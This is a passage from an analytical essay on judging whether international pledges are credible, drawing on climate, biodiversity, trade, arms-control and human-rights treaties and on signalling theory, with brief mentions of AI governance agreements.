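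Where emissions cuts really have to wait, spending is a better test than emissions. A country with no affordable way to make clean steel may have little to show in its emissions figures for a decade, but it can pay for trial furnaces and power lines this year. The test should count what the country has paid out, because spending can fall far behind commitments, as the Green Climate Fund's record shows.

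A sincere promiser also has reason to take steps that successors will find hard to reverse. In the flood-plain example, the solution is a law against building there. Rogelj and colleagues favour legally binding targets for a similar reason, to guard against political turnover, but they add that neither laws nor plans guarantee the result. Britain and Canada both put their net-zero targets into law, yet in 2025 UNEP found both on course to miss their nearer-term targets. A pledge without a law behind it can disappear faster. Joe Biden's administration adopted a goal of net zero by 2050 in 2021, and in January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Closing a mine or building a rail line is usually harder to undo than a law or a pledge. This test can conflict with learning, because a government that locks in one technology early may choose the wrong one. It can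 avoid much of the conflict by fixing the duty to cut emissions and leaving the method open.

Finally, those making the promise should give a reason for the schedule that others can check. The European Commission did this when it cited missing technical standards in its proposal to postpone some AI obligations. The reason has to fit both the length of the delay and the party that benefits from it. A government that cites the long life of its power plants should have stopped approving new coal plants. If a government cites immature technology, it should be able to say what it is waiting for and what it will do if the technology never arrives.

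## Do vague targets predict failure?

A commitment with a deadline next year can still be empty if nobody can tell what would break it. Negotiators can leave open what the parties must do, as in a labour accord attached to the North American trade agreement, which required governments to "provide for high labor standards". They can also leave open who must act, by setting a global total without dividing it among countries, or how strong the requirement is, by writing "should" or "are encouraged to" instead of "shall".

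*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have authorised outsiders, such as courts, to interpret and apply it. Each can vary independently. For example, the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise but explicitly non-binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, though its language was mostly general.

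These dimensions only partly match the three kinds of vagueness. Obligation corresponds to how strong the requirement is, and precision to what the parties must do and, by extension, who must do it. Delegation determines who decides what a vague rule means. American antitrust law prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a very loose phrase, but courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. Most international agreements have no such court, so governments usually interpret vague rules for themselves. Vagueness is therefore a worse sign when whoever makes a promise also gets to interpret it.

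### The Paris drafting changes

Abbott and colleagues believe vague treaty language is usually deliberate, and the history of the Paris Agreement supports them. At the 2013 Warsaw climate conference, governments preparing the treaty changed the term for national pledges from "commitments" to "contributions" after China and India objected to language that would give them the same kind of duty as rich countries.

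The other change came in the last hours of the Paris conference. In the final draft of Article 4.4, developed countries "shall" lead by adopting economy-wide emissions targets, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. American officials refused to accept "shall", because a new legal duty to cut emissions would probably have needed Senate approval, which they had little hope of getting. The organisers treated the word as a drafting error, and an official read out the change to "should" among other technical corrections.

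The agreement still obliges each country to submit a pledge and to pursue measures aimed at achieving it, but not to achieve it. The French president, François Hollande, congratulated the delegates on "a binding agreement", in remarks that Gardiner quotes. He was right that the procedural duties are binding, but the phrase misleadingly implies that the emissions pledges are too.

A legal duty to submit plans may make countries more likely to do so. Countries must submit climate pledges but have no such duty to submit national biodiversity plans, according to Carbon Brief's *UK belatedly publishes nature pledge at COP16 in Rome*. By November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new climate pledges, according to a draft decision for that month's climate conference, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Close to 60 percent of the 196 parties to the biodiversity convention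 had produced plans, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). But climate pledges also get more public attention, so the difference may have little to do with the law. The climate draft also contains an example of weak obligation, since it "invites" parties to meet an existing 31 December deadline for reports.

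Clear pledges can still be hard to compare when their base years and deadlines differ. In the first round of Paris pledges, the United States promised to cut emissions to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. The European Union promised at least 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2030, and Japan promised 26 percent below 2013 levels, also by 2030. American emissions were roughly 15 percent higher in 2005 than in 1990, so a 26 percent cut from the 2005 level would bring them to only about 15 percent below the 1990 level.

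China promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 60 to 65 percent from 2005 to 2030. If its economy quadrupled over that period, a 60 percent cut would allow emissions to rise by 60 percent. Specialists can convert different countries' pledges to a common basis if they have data and a growth forecast, but readers who see only the headline percentages cannot tell which country has promised most.

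### Evidence from the Aichi targets

The most direct test of whether wording matters comes from biodiversity policy. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty on nature, adopted 20 targets in Japan's Aichi prefecture, most of them due by 2020. The targets are useful for isolating the effect of precision because their wording varied widely while the parties were the same and the deadlines similar.

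For *Relating characteristics of global biodiversity targets to reported progress* (2019), Green, Buchanan and colleagues divided the targets into 54 elements and invited 441 specialists to rate them. The 49 who took part scored each element from 0 to 10 on how specific, measurable, ambitious, realistic, unambiguous and scalable it was. "Scalable" meant that it applied at global, regional and national levels. The researchers then compared each element's median score with the progress reported for it in two global assessments. The UN's 2014 *Global Biodiversity Outlook* covered 47 of the elements, and a draft by IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, covered 45.

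The table shows their regression coefficients as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2.5 means that each extra point on the experts' scale was associated with 2.5 times the odds of being in a better progress category. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

| Criterion | 2014 UN assessment | IPBES draft |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Scalable | 4.5* | 7.5 |
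| Unambiguous | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Measurable | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Specific | 2.4* | 2.2* |
| Ambitious | 0.5* | 0.4* |

Clearer and more measurable elements made more progress, but the estimates are very uncertain. For measurability in the UN assessment, the standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 1.1 to 5.6. Green and colleagues call their results indicative because only 49 people took part, most of them from the UN regional group that includes western Europe.

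Clear wording may not have caused the progress. The researchers tested one criterion at a time, and many of the scores rose and fell together, so the apparent effect of measurability may be due to realism. The experts rated the elements in January 2018, more than three years after the UN published its progress scores, and an expert who knows that an element is going well may be inclined to call it realistic. Subject matter may also explain both the clear wording and the progress, because governments find it easier to create a nature reserve than to change how people farm, and a clear target for a reserve is also easier to write.

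The progress scores also have weaknesses. UN assessments of this kind draw partly on national reports, although governments did not grade the elements directly. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5*, for example, used national reports alongside indicators and research. Green and colleagues also had to drop elements whose progress was unknown, and these may well have been among the least measurable.

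Target 11 allows a comparison within a single subject because it combined percentages for protected land and sea with requirements that the areas be well chosen, well connected and equitably managed. The experts rated the percentages as much clearer than the quality requirements. IEMA's *World fails to hit any 2020 biodiversity targets* reports that by 2020 governments had met the percentages but not the quality requirements. Many people considered Target 11 the most successful of the 20 and partly credited its percentages, according to BirdLife's *A site conservation target for the post-2020 global biodiversity framework* (2019). But many protected areas lie in remote mountains that face little pressure, and some have not stopped the loss of natural land cover inside their borders. Governments may have focused on the percentages because they were the easiest part of the target to meet once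 it was expressed in numbers.

The final results were poor for clear and vague targets alike. The world fully achieved none of the 20 Aichi biodiversity targets and partially achieved six. "Partially" is generous, since the Convention on Biological Diversity used that label for any target with at least one element achieved. According to Down To Earth (2020), governments had reported that they were on track to meet 34 percent of their national targets and to exceed another 3 percent. Those reports may have been accurate, because a country can meet a national target that is weaker than the global one.

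### The 2022 replacements

In 2022, governments replaced the Aichi targets with the Kunming-Montreal framework, which has 23 targets for 2030. Some have numbers, such as conserving 30 percent of land and sea, restoring 30 percent of degraded ecosystems, halving the rate at which invasive species arrive and cutting harmful subsidies by $500 billion a year. Others are still vague. *COP17* (Dwyer, 2026) quotes a target to bring the loss of important natural areas "close to zero" and another to "significantly reduce extinction risk".

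Numerical global targets seem to encourage countries to set numerical targets of their own. Immerzeel, Kok and colleagues (2026), in *From global ambition to national commitments*, analysed 2,208 national targets from 140 parties. On average, 53 percent of parties set a numerical target where the global one had a number, compared with 36 percent where it had none. If governments keep their pledges, they will protect 27.5 percent of land by 2030, close to the goal of 30 percent. That would be an increase of 11.8 percentage points in a decade, compared with 2.3 in the previous one.

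So far, global biodiversity targets with clear percentages do not appear to be making better progress than the others. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) gives, for each global target, the share of related national targets that governments rate as achieved or on track. Among the first ten global targets, that share averages 41 percent both for the four with clear percentages (restoration, conservation, invasive species and pollution) and for the other six. The convention's overall scores, which include independent indicators, average 0.40 for the four and 0.47 for the six.

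Ten targets at the halfway point are a small sample, and the comparison probably favours the vague ones, because a government can more easily rate itself on track to "significantly" reduce something than to cut it by 50 percent. Still, the comparison is a useful check on the Aichi result, and it does not support the idea that adding a number is enough.

Even a target with a number and a date may leave out who is responsible for meeting it. The subsidy target assigns no country a particular share of the $500 billion, and only about 5 percent of countries have set their own figure, according to a Carbon Brief analysis reported in Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026). 84 percent of countries also missed the target's 2025 deadline for identifying their harmful subsidies, according to Viglione and Dwyer's *84% of nations miss deadline to identify ‘nature-harming’ subsidies by 2025* (2026).

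### When ambiguity helps

A good argument for vague agreements is that governments that disagree about details may be able to agree on general words now and sharpen them later. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments and firms often prefer less precise or less binding arrangements, and that these have real advantages. The general language of the 1985 ozone convention led within two years to the detailed rules of the Montreal Protocol. European courts and regulators turned the mostly imprecise competition rules in the European Economic Community's founding treaty into a substantial body of law.

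But vague targets don't always become precise later. The 1992 climate convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without defining the word. The Kyoto Protocol introduced numerical targets five years later, and the Paris Agreement then let each country choose its own. The European rules became precise because a court had the authority to interpret them, and the ozone rules became precise because governments negotiated a second treaty. Ambiguity in a first agreement is easier to defend if the text gives some body the power to settle its meaning, or sets a date for agreeing the missing numbers. If several rounds of negotiation pass without either, the ambiguity looks more like evasion.

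Precise wording can also hide how little a target requires. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 changes nothing, while a sign telling them to "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40. Exact wording can also define exceptions and loopholes that weaken a rule. In the Aichi study, ambition was not significantly related to progress, but the experts gave most elements similar ambition scores, so the study could hardly have detected a relationship. Its strongest predictor of progress was realism, which a negotiator can improve by promising less.

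### What to look for in a target

A reader can check a target for a number, a date, a named duty-holder and a stated method of measurement. The evidence that these features matter is uneven. The Aichi study supports measurability, but could not test whether having a date helps because every target had one. The case for naming a duty-holder rests mainly on examples such as the subsidy target.

| Provision | Number | Date | Duty-holder | Method of measurement |
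|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto emissions targets | One for each rich country | 2008–2012 | Each listed country | Emissions against a base year, usually 1990 |
| Paris Agreement, Article 4.4 | None | None | Developed countries as a group | Each country chooses its base year |
| Conserving land and sea | 30% | 2030 | No national shares | Clear for area, weak for quality |
| Cutting harmful subsidies | $500 billion a year | 2030 | No national shares | Most countries missed the deadline to identify them |

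A commitment should name a particular government, company or office as responsible. Naming a group helps less, because each member can wait for the others to act. The 2022 biodiversity framework called for at least $20 billion a year in aid by 2025, mainly from developed countries, but reported public funding averaged about $4.4 billion a year from 2020 to 2023. Even a named party can decline if the text says "should" or "where appropriate", the phrase that qualifies the promise of outside testing in the 2026 Paris Call on AI.

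The Kyoto Protocol had all four features and still did little to slow global emissions. Its precision did make some failures easy to see. When Canada exceeded its limit, there was no need to argue about what the limit was. A promise that lacks a number or doesn't say who must meet it is therefore a reason for suspicion, especially if whoever made it could easily have supplied the missing detail. But having all four features is only weak evidence of a genuine commitment.

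## How much do verification and enforcement matter?

Everyone could see that Canada had exceeded its Kyoto limit, but that did not make Canada cut its emissions. An instrument can have either verification or enforcement without the other. Verification only finds a breach, while enforcement attaches consequences to it. The parties may fix those consequences in advance or simply be able to impose them when a breach occurs.

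| Verification | Enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The World Trade Organization (WTO), where panels hear complaints and can open the way to retaliation |
| Yes | No | The Paris Agreement, where experts review countries' emissions reports but nobody can penalise a missed pledge |
| Very little | Yes | Early limits on oil discharges from tankers, which carried fines but were very hard to police at sea |
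| No | Hardly any | The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and sends complaints to the UN Security Council |

Verification can be enough on its own when exposure removes the benefit of cheating. A government that secretly builds more missiles than a treaty allows has an advantage only until its rival finds out and builds more too. But a government that burns more coal than it promised keeps the cheap electricity even after it is found out, so someone has to penalize the breach. Penalties rarely help without verification, because a breach has to be found before anyone can punish it.

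### The review of 224 treaty studies

The broadest evidence comes from a ten-year project led by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman describes the search in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties, as Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

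The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to torture, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic. This is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. A Z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so four times as much data would typically double it even if the effect stayed the same. The pooled results are therefore better evidence of whether a group of treaties had a detectable effect than of how large that effect was.

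Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. The table combines these results with the number of treaties that had enforcement mechanisms, as reported in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
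| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four fields |

Some treaties may even have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child went on to have worse human rights practices and more child labour. GATT, a trade agreement not meant to reduce child labour, was associated with one of the largest reductions in the review.

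The team also compared four types of mechanism in treaties outside trade and finance. Transparency mechanisms let parties share information, oversight mechanisms let somebody monitor the parties, complaint mechanisms help settle grievances, and enforcement mechanisms punish breaches. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms.

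That advice is much stronger than the evidence for it. Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only two had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. The analysis may include many estimates of their effects, but anything else the two treaties had in common could explain their better results. For example, they might have had fewer parties, and the team found signs that treaties negotiated in smaller groups have larger effects.

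How the team coded enforcement also matters. Poirier told Nautilus that a treaty had an enforcement mechanism if it foresaw a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. This measures whether a penalty exists on paper, so a penalty that nobody has ever imposed counts the same as one that governments fear. It also leaves out informal pressure. The team's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, described enforcement more broadly, including "naming and shaming" and measures that states use outside the treaty text.

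Governments also choose which treaties get penalties. They may accept an enforcement clause because they already intend to comply, in which case the clause reflects their intentions rather than causing their compliance. Or they may add one because they expect cheating, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. Comparing existing treaties cannot separate these possibilities.

The team also found that treaties' effects were largest in studies that measured from signing, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from entry into force. This makes it less likely that penalties explain most of the effect, because legal penalties normally apply only after a treaty enters into force. Governments may have changed their behaviour early to avoid trouble later, or they may already have been changing it when they signed.

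Outside trade and finance, 31 of the 33 treaties had no enforcement, so the results for oversight and transparency mostly reflect monitoring without enforcement and do not show that verification is useless.

The same counts suggest that missing enforcement is a weak warning sign, because it is also common among successful treaties. Enforcement was missing from 94 percent of the treaties in the five fields where treaties had no measurable effect, and from 55 percent of those in the field where they did well. If a treaty is equally likely to belong to either group, learning that it has no enforcement clause raises the chance that it belongs to the unsuccessful group from 50 to about 63 percent. This estimate is rough because it treats every treaty in a field as if it matched the field's average, and an ineffective treaty need not be a shadow solution.

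### The dispute over why states comply

Two groups of scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether treaties need penalties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case that they usually don't. This position is called the managerial view because it treats a breach as a problem for the parties to manage together.

Chayes and Chayes gave practical reasons to expect governments to keep their treaties. Officials do not have time to reassess whether each rule still serves the national interest, so ministries follow rules by default, and an official who wants to break one has to persuade the others. Governments also help write their treaties, through long negotiations that fit the text to their interests and sometimes change how they see those interests. When a government does fall short, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or social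 and economic changes it could not control. In those cases, clearer rules, technical help and more openness are better remedies than sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

Chayes and Chayes described the tendency of nations to comply with their obligations only as a useful assumption. They pointed out that nobody could test the often-repeated claim that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to turn that into a compliance rate.

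Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high but pointed out that governments can choose treaties they already know they can keep. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and in a district that made no cuts. She finds few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

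The board member failed to control for difficulty. The equivalent for a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention in a footnote that members of the International Whaling Convention fully complied with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Arms control fits the argument reasonably well. SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required real cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides had planned. In trade, by contrast, deeper commitments and stronger enforcement arrived together. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. In the 1990s, when governments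 agreed to much larger reductions in trade barriers, they also created the WTO, where a ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it.

The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain. START cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent and another treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, but neither treaty provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that such deep agreements exist, but reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the cuts might have happened anyway. That may be right, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because its defenders can reclassify any deep agreement without penalties as shallow by changing their estimate of what would have happened without it.

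It is also unclear whether enforcement made the trade agreements possible. Governments that wanted deeper integration may have wanted stronger courts for the same reason. Trading partners can also respond to a tariff increase by raising their own tariffs, whether or not a treaty mentions it. This may explain why the 11 trade and finance treaties without enforcement clauses did well in Hoffman's review.

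Deliberate cheating does happen. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to nearly 36,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about the ones it knew of. Unclear wording explains some of the disputes, particularly over what counted as a naval base, but it doesn't explain the oversized ships, which all of these countries were able to measure.

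The two views lead to different judgments of a weak agreement. On the managerial view, missing penalties mean very little, and whether poorer parties get help matters more. On the enforcement view, missing penalties matter in proportion to what an agreement requires of its parties. A shallow agreement can do without penalties, but one that supposedly requires great sacrifices and has no way to deal with cheats deserves suspicion.

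### Why deeper agreements need larger penalties

A small example makes the connection between depth and enforcement more exact. Suppose two countries share a polluted lake. Each country gains 4 points for every unit of pollution that either one cuts, and a country that cuts *x* units loses *x*² points.

Without an agreement, each country looks only at its own benefit from cutting *x* units, 4*x* − *x*², which is highest at a cut of 2 units. If the countries count the benefit to both, the best cut is 4 units each. An agreement can require anything in between. In an agreement of depth *d*, each country promises to cut 2 + *d* units.

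If both keep the agreement, each gains 4*d* − *d*² compared with having no agreement. If one country cheats by going back to 2 units while the other keeps its promise, the cheater gains a further *d*², so doubling the depth quadruples the gain from cheating.

To deter cheating, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the temptation, *d*². If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, the penalty itself must be at least *d*²/*p*.

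| Depth of agreement | Gain to each country if both comply | Extra gain from cheating | Penalty needed if inspectors always catch cheats | Penalty needed if they catch half | Penalty needed if they catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 40 |

Better verification can thus make up for weaker penalties, up to a point. If inspectors never catch anyone, no penalty is large enough. The table also shows that a modest agreement, of depth 1, secures three-quarters of the possible gain and needs only a quarter of the penalty. That result depends on the costs I have assumed. If the problem has a dangerous threshold, going three-quarters of the way might achieve very little.

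Countries can usually leave an agreement, which the table doesn't account for. Suppose a country that leaves loses *E* points of reputation and goodwill. A country caught cheating can accept the penalty or leave, and will choose whichever loses it fewer points. At depth 2, with inspectors who catch half of all cheats, a penalty of 8 is just enough to deter cheating. But if *E* is only 1, the expected loss from cheating falls from 4 points to 0.5, and a higher penalty would not raise it.

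Downs and colleagues use a different model, in which the penalty is a trade war. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and if either breaks an agreement to lower them, both return to high tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent reduction. Larger reductions need longer punishments, and even the threat of a permanent trade war cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent.

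### Oil tankers

Most comparisons of treaties do not separate the effects of enforcement from those of differences between countries and problems. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) studies a case that avoids much of this difficulty, because governments tried two kinds of rule against the same pollution.

Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage, and then pump the oily water into the sea. One rule limited how much oil a tanker could discharge. Another required owners to install equipment that reduced the oily waste, such as separate tanks for seawater. The industry had strong financial reasons to break both rules, and both applied to the same countries over the same period, but compliance with the equipment rule was much higher.

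The discharge limit was precise, at 60 litres of oil per mile, but an inspector in a patrol plane had little hope of measuring that, or of proving afterwards which ship had left a slick. Equipment is much easier to check. A surveyor can inspect a ship's tanks whenever it is in port, and port authorities can detain a ship that lacks the required tanks, which costs its owner far more than a typical fine. Shipbuilders and insurers also had little reason to help an owner cheat. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) describes this approach as coercing compliance by preventing most violations. Proposals to verify AI agreements by tracking computer chips rely on a similar idea.

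The comparison does not separate verification from enforcement, since the equipment rule improved both. It also measures compliance, not pollution, and a ship with the right tanks could still pollute. But separate tanks keep most of the seawater away from the oil, so compliance and results are closely connected here. If negotiators regulate something nobody can observe when an observable alternative is available, that is a reason for suspicion.

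### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Governments can take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, held a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the power to inspect the plant. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

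Inspections might not have uncovered the Soviet programme, because vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as biological weapons factories. UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than any ordinary treaty would give them, and they still needed four years, until 1995, to get the government to admit that it had produced biological weapons. But inspections would have made the programme riskier and more expensive to hide.

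The case also shows that weak verification can't be used to identify which parties are insincere, though it makes them harder to tell from sincere ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the same treaty, which had no inspections. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, while the Soviet Union used the treaty as cover.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system. Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States withdrew its support. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on its agenda and a deadline of the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty's ban with an AI verification system. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. The parties do exchange information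 each year, but a government can leave a secret laboratory out of its report, and UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, treats these exchanges as separate from verification.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

Kyoto had both verification and a penalty. Expert teams reviewed countries' emissions reports, and a country that exceeded its limit for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the difference in the next period, plus another 30 percent. It also had to write a plan for doing so and lost the right to sell emissions permits. Gardiner quotes an American environmental lawyer who called the compliance terms "as good as it gets in international relations".

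Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they were well above that level throughout the period. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave. It estimated that buying enough permits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Leaving required a year's notice and carried no penalty, and the withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the period ended. Japan met its first target with the help of purchased permits and stayed in the treaty, but refused to take on a second target. Gardiner writes, incorrectly, that Japan also missed its target and withdrew.

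The penalty also took effect only in a later period, so a country that expected to face it could offset it by negotiating a looser target for that period. The protocol required a formal amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and governments never adopted one. The penalty was therefore another backloaded promise, which later Canadian governments would have had to keep.

Kyoto's enforcement worked better on smaller matters. In 2008 its compliance committee suspended Greece from emissions trading over problems with the country's system for counting emissions. Greece fixed the problems and regained its trading rights within months. The managerial view explains part of this, since the problem was administrative. But the penalty also took effect immediately, and Greece had much less to lose by complying than by staying suspended.

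### Penalties that governments can use

A penalty clause deserves credit only if somebody can use it and leaving the agreement would be worse for the offender than accepting the penalty. Many clauses fail the first condition. General treaty law lets governments suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach, but *Strong States’ Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* describes this as very unlikely, especially with treaties on human rights or nuclear weapons. Ending a ban on torture because one government broke it would only remove protection from everyone else.

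A clause can also stop working after governments have agreed to it, which someone scoring an agreement from its text alone would miss. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses a dispute can now appeal to a body that cannot rule, which gives it back much of the veto it had under GATT.

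A treaty can also be enforced more strongly than its text suggests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no list of penalties and allows a country to leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the Security Council still imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. The sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

How hard it is to leave an agreement therefore depends on what a country would lose outside it as well as on the notice period. Negotiators can make leaving harder by tying membership to something governments already want. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with non-members, whereas Canada lost no trade when it left the Kyoto Protocol.

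## When does signing or pledging reveal a real commitment?

Canada's signature on the Kyoto Protocol was poor evidence of what Canada would do. Some signatures are better evidence than others, and economists explain the difference with the theory of signalling. The theory applies when one party knows something about itself that others can't see, such as whether it means to keep a promise. A costly signal is an act that can reveal this hidden fact because it is worthwhile for a sincere party but not for an insincere one.

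Suppose a pledge earns goodwill worth *b* points. Signing costs a sincere party *s* points and an insincere party *i* points. The sincere party signs if *s* is less than *b*, and the insincere party stays away if *b* is less than *i*. The pledge therefore separates them only when

s < b < i

A hypothetical climate club admits only governments that have already closed their oldest coal plants. Closing them leaves an insincere government 8 points worse off, but a sincere one only 2, because it also values the cleaner air. If membership brings 5 points of goodwill, a sincere government gains 3 points overall by closing its plants and joining, while an insincere one would lose 3, so only sincere governments join.

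If the club instead drops its entry requirement and accepts a promise to close the plants later, a sincere government still expects to lose 2 points, because it will keep its word. An insincere one can sign and do nothing, losing perhaps 1 point to bad publicity. Both sign, so membership doesn't show which governments are sincere. If the goodwill from signing then fell to 1.5 points, only the insincere governments would sign.

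Real signals usually fall between these extremes, partly because goodwill depends on who else has signed. For the club with the entry requirement, suppose that half of all governments are sincere and that observers award each member 10 points multiplied by the sincere share of the membership. If only sincere governments joined, membership would earn 10 points, so an insincere government would gain by giving up 8 to get in. Insincere governments would keep joining until they made up a fifth of the members and goodwill had fallen to 8. Learning that a government is a member would then raise the probability that it is sincere from 50 to 80 percent.

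### Cheap talk

A statement can be informative even when the speaker gives up nothing to make it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982, in which one party knows a fact and sends a message about it, and another party acts on the message. The closer their interests, the more the message can reveal.

Suppose a country's drought has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only that country knows the figure. A neighbour upstream wants to release an amount of water equal to the severity, but the dry country always wants 0.1 more than that. The neighbour can't trust an exact figure, because the dry country would inflate it. It can trust a rougher message, "mild" for anything below 0.3 and "severe" for anything above. It then releases 0.15 or 0.65, the average for each range. A country at exactly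 0.3 wants 0.4, equally far from both amounts, so the dry country never gains by lying. If it wanted at least 0.25 extra, the neighbour could learn nothing from words alone.

A government that pledges in order to earn goodwill wants observers to think it sincere whether or not it is, so a pledge that requires no sacrifice reveals nothing about its sincerity. Such statements are more informative when parties are trying to coordinate. For example, a government that announces which clean fuel its ports will supply normally wants shipowners to believe the truth, because otherwise ships that can't use that fuel will turn up.

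### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to make their intentions believable to other states. They can sink costs by paying for something now, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their own hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a threat so publicly that voters would punish a retreat.

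In risk governance, a government sinks costs when it hires and trains inspectors before a treaty takes effect. It ties its hands when it passes a law that lets citizens sue if it misses a target.

A sincere party gives up less by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise (tying its hands) than by spending money up front (sinking costs), because it never incurs the penalty if it keeps its word. But observers have to believe that the penalty will be imposed and that it will fall on someone who matters to the promiser. Kyoto's penalty met neither condition. Sinking costs avoids this problem because the money is already spent, but for the same reason it does little to stop a later government from changing its mind.

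In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, provided the costs are high enough to deter bluffers. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two more kinds and tests all four in experiments. All four made promises more credible when the costs were high. One of the new kinds, "reducible costs", also did so when the costs were low. A party incurs these costs at the start and can later recover part of them, as with a deposit. Analysts have since used these categories to judge the promises of AI developers.

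### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a good test of pledges that governments can break with little penalty. A government that breaks one mostly harms its own citizens, so other governments have little reason to retaliate. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared ratification with practice in 166 countries over nearly forty years. She used ratings of genocide, torture, fair trials and civil liberties, and measured women's political equality by the share of men in parliament.

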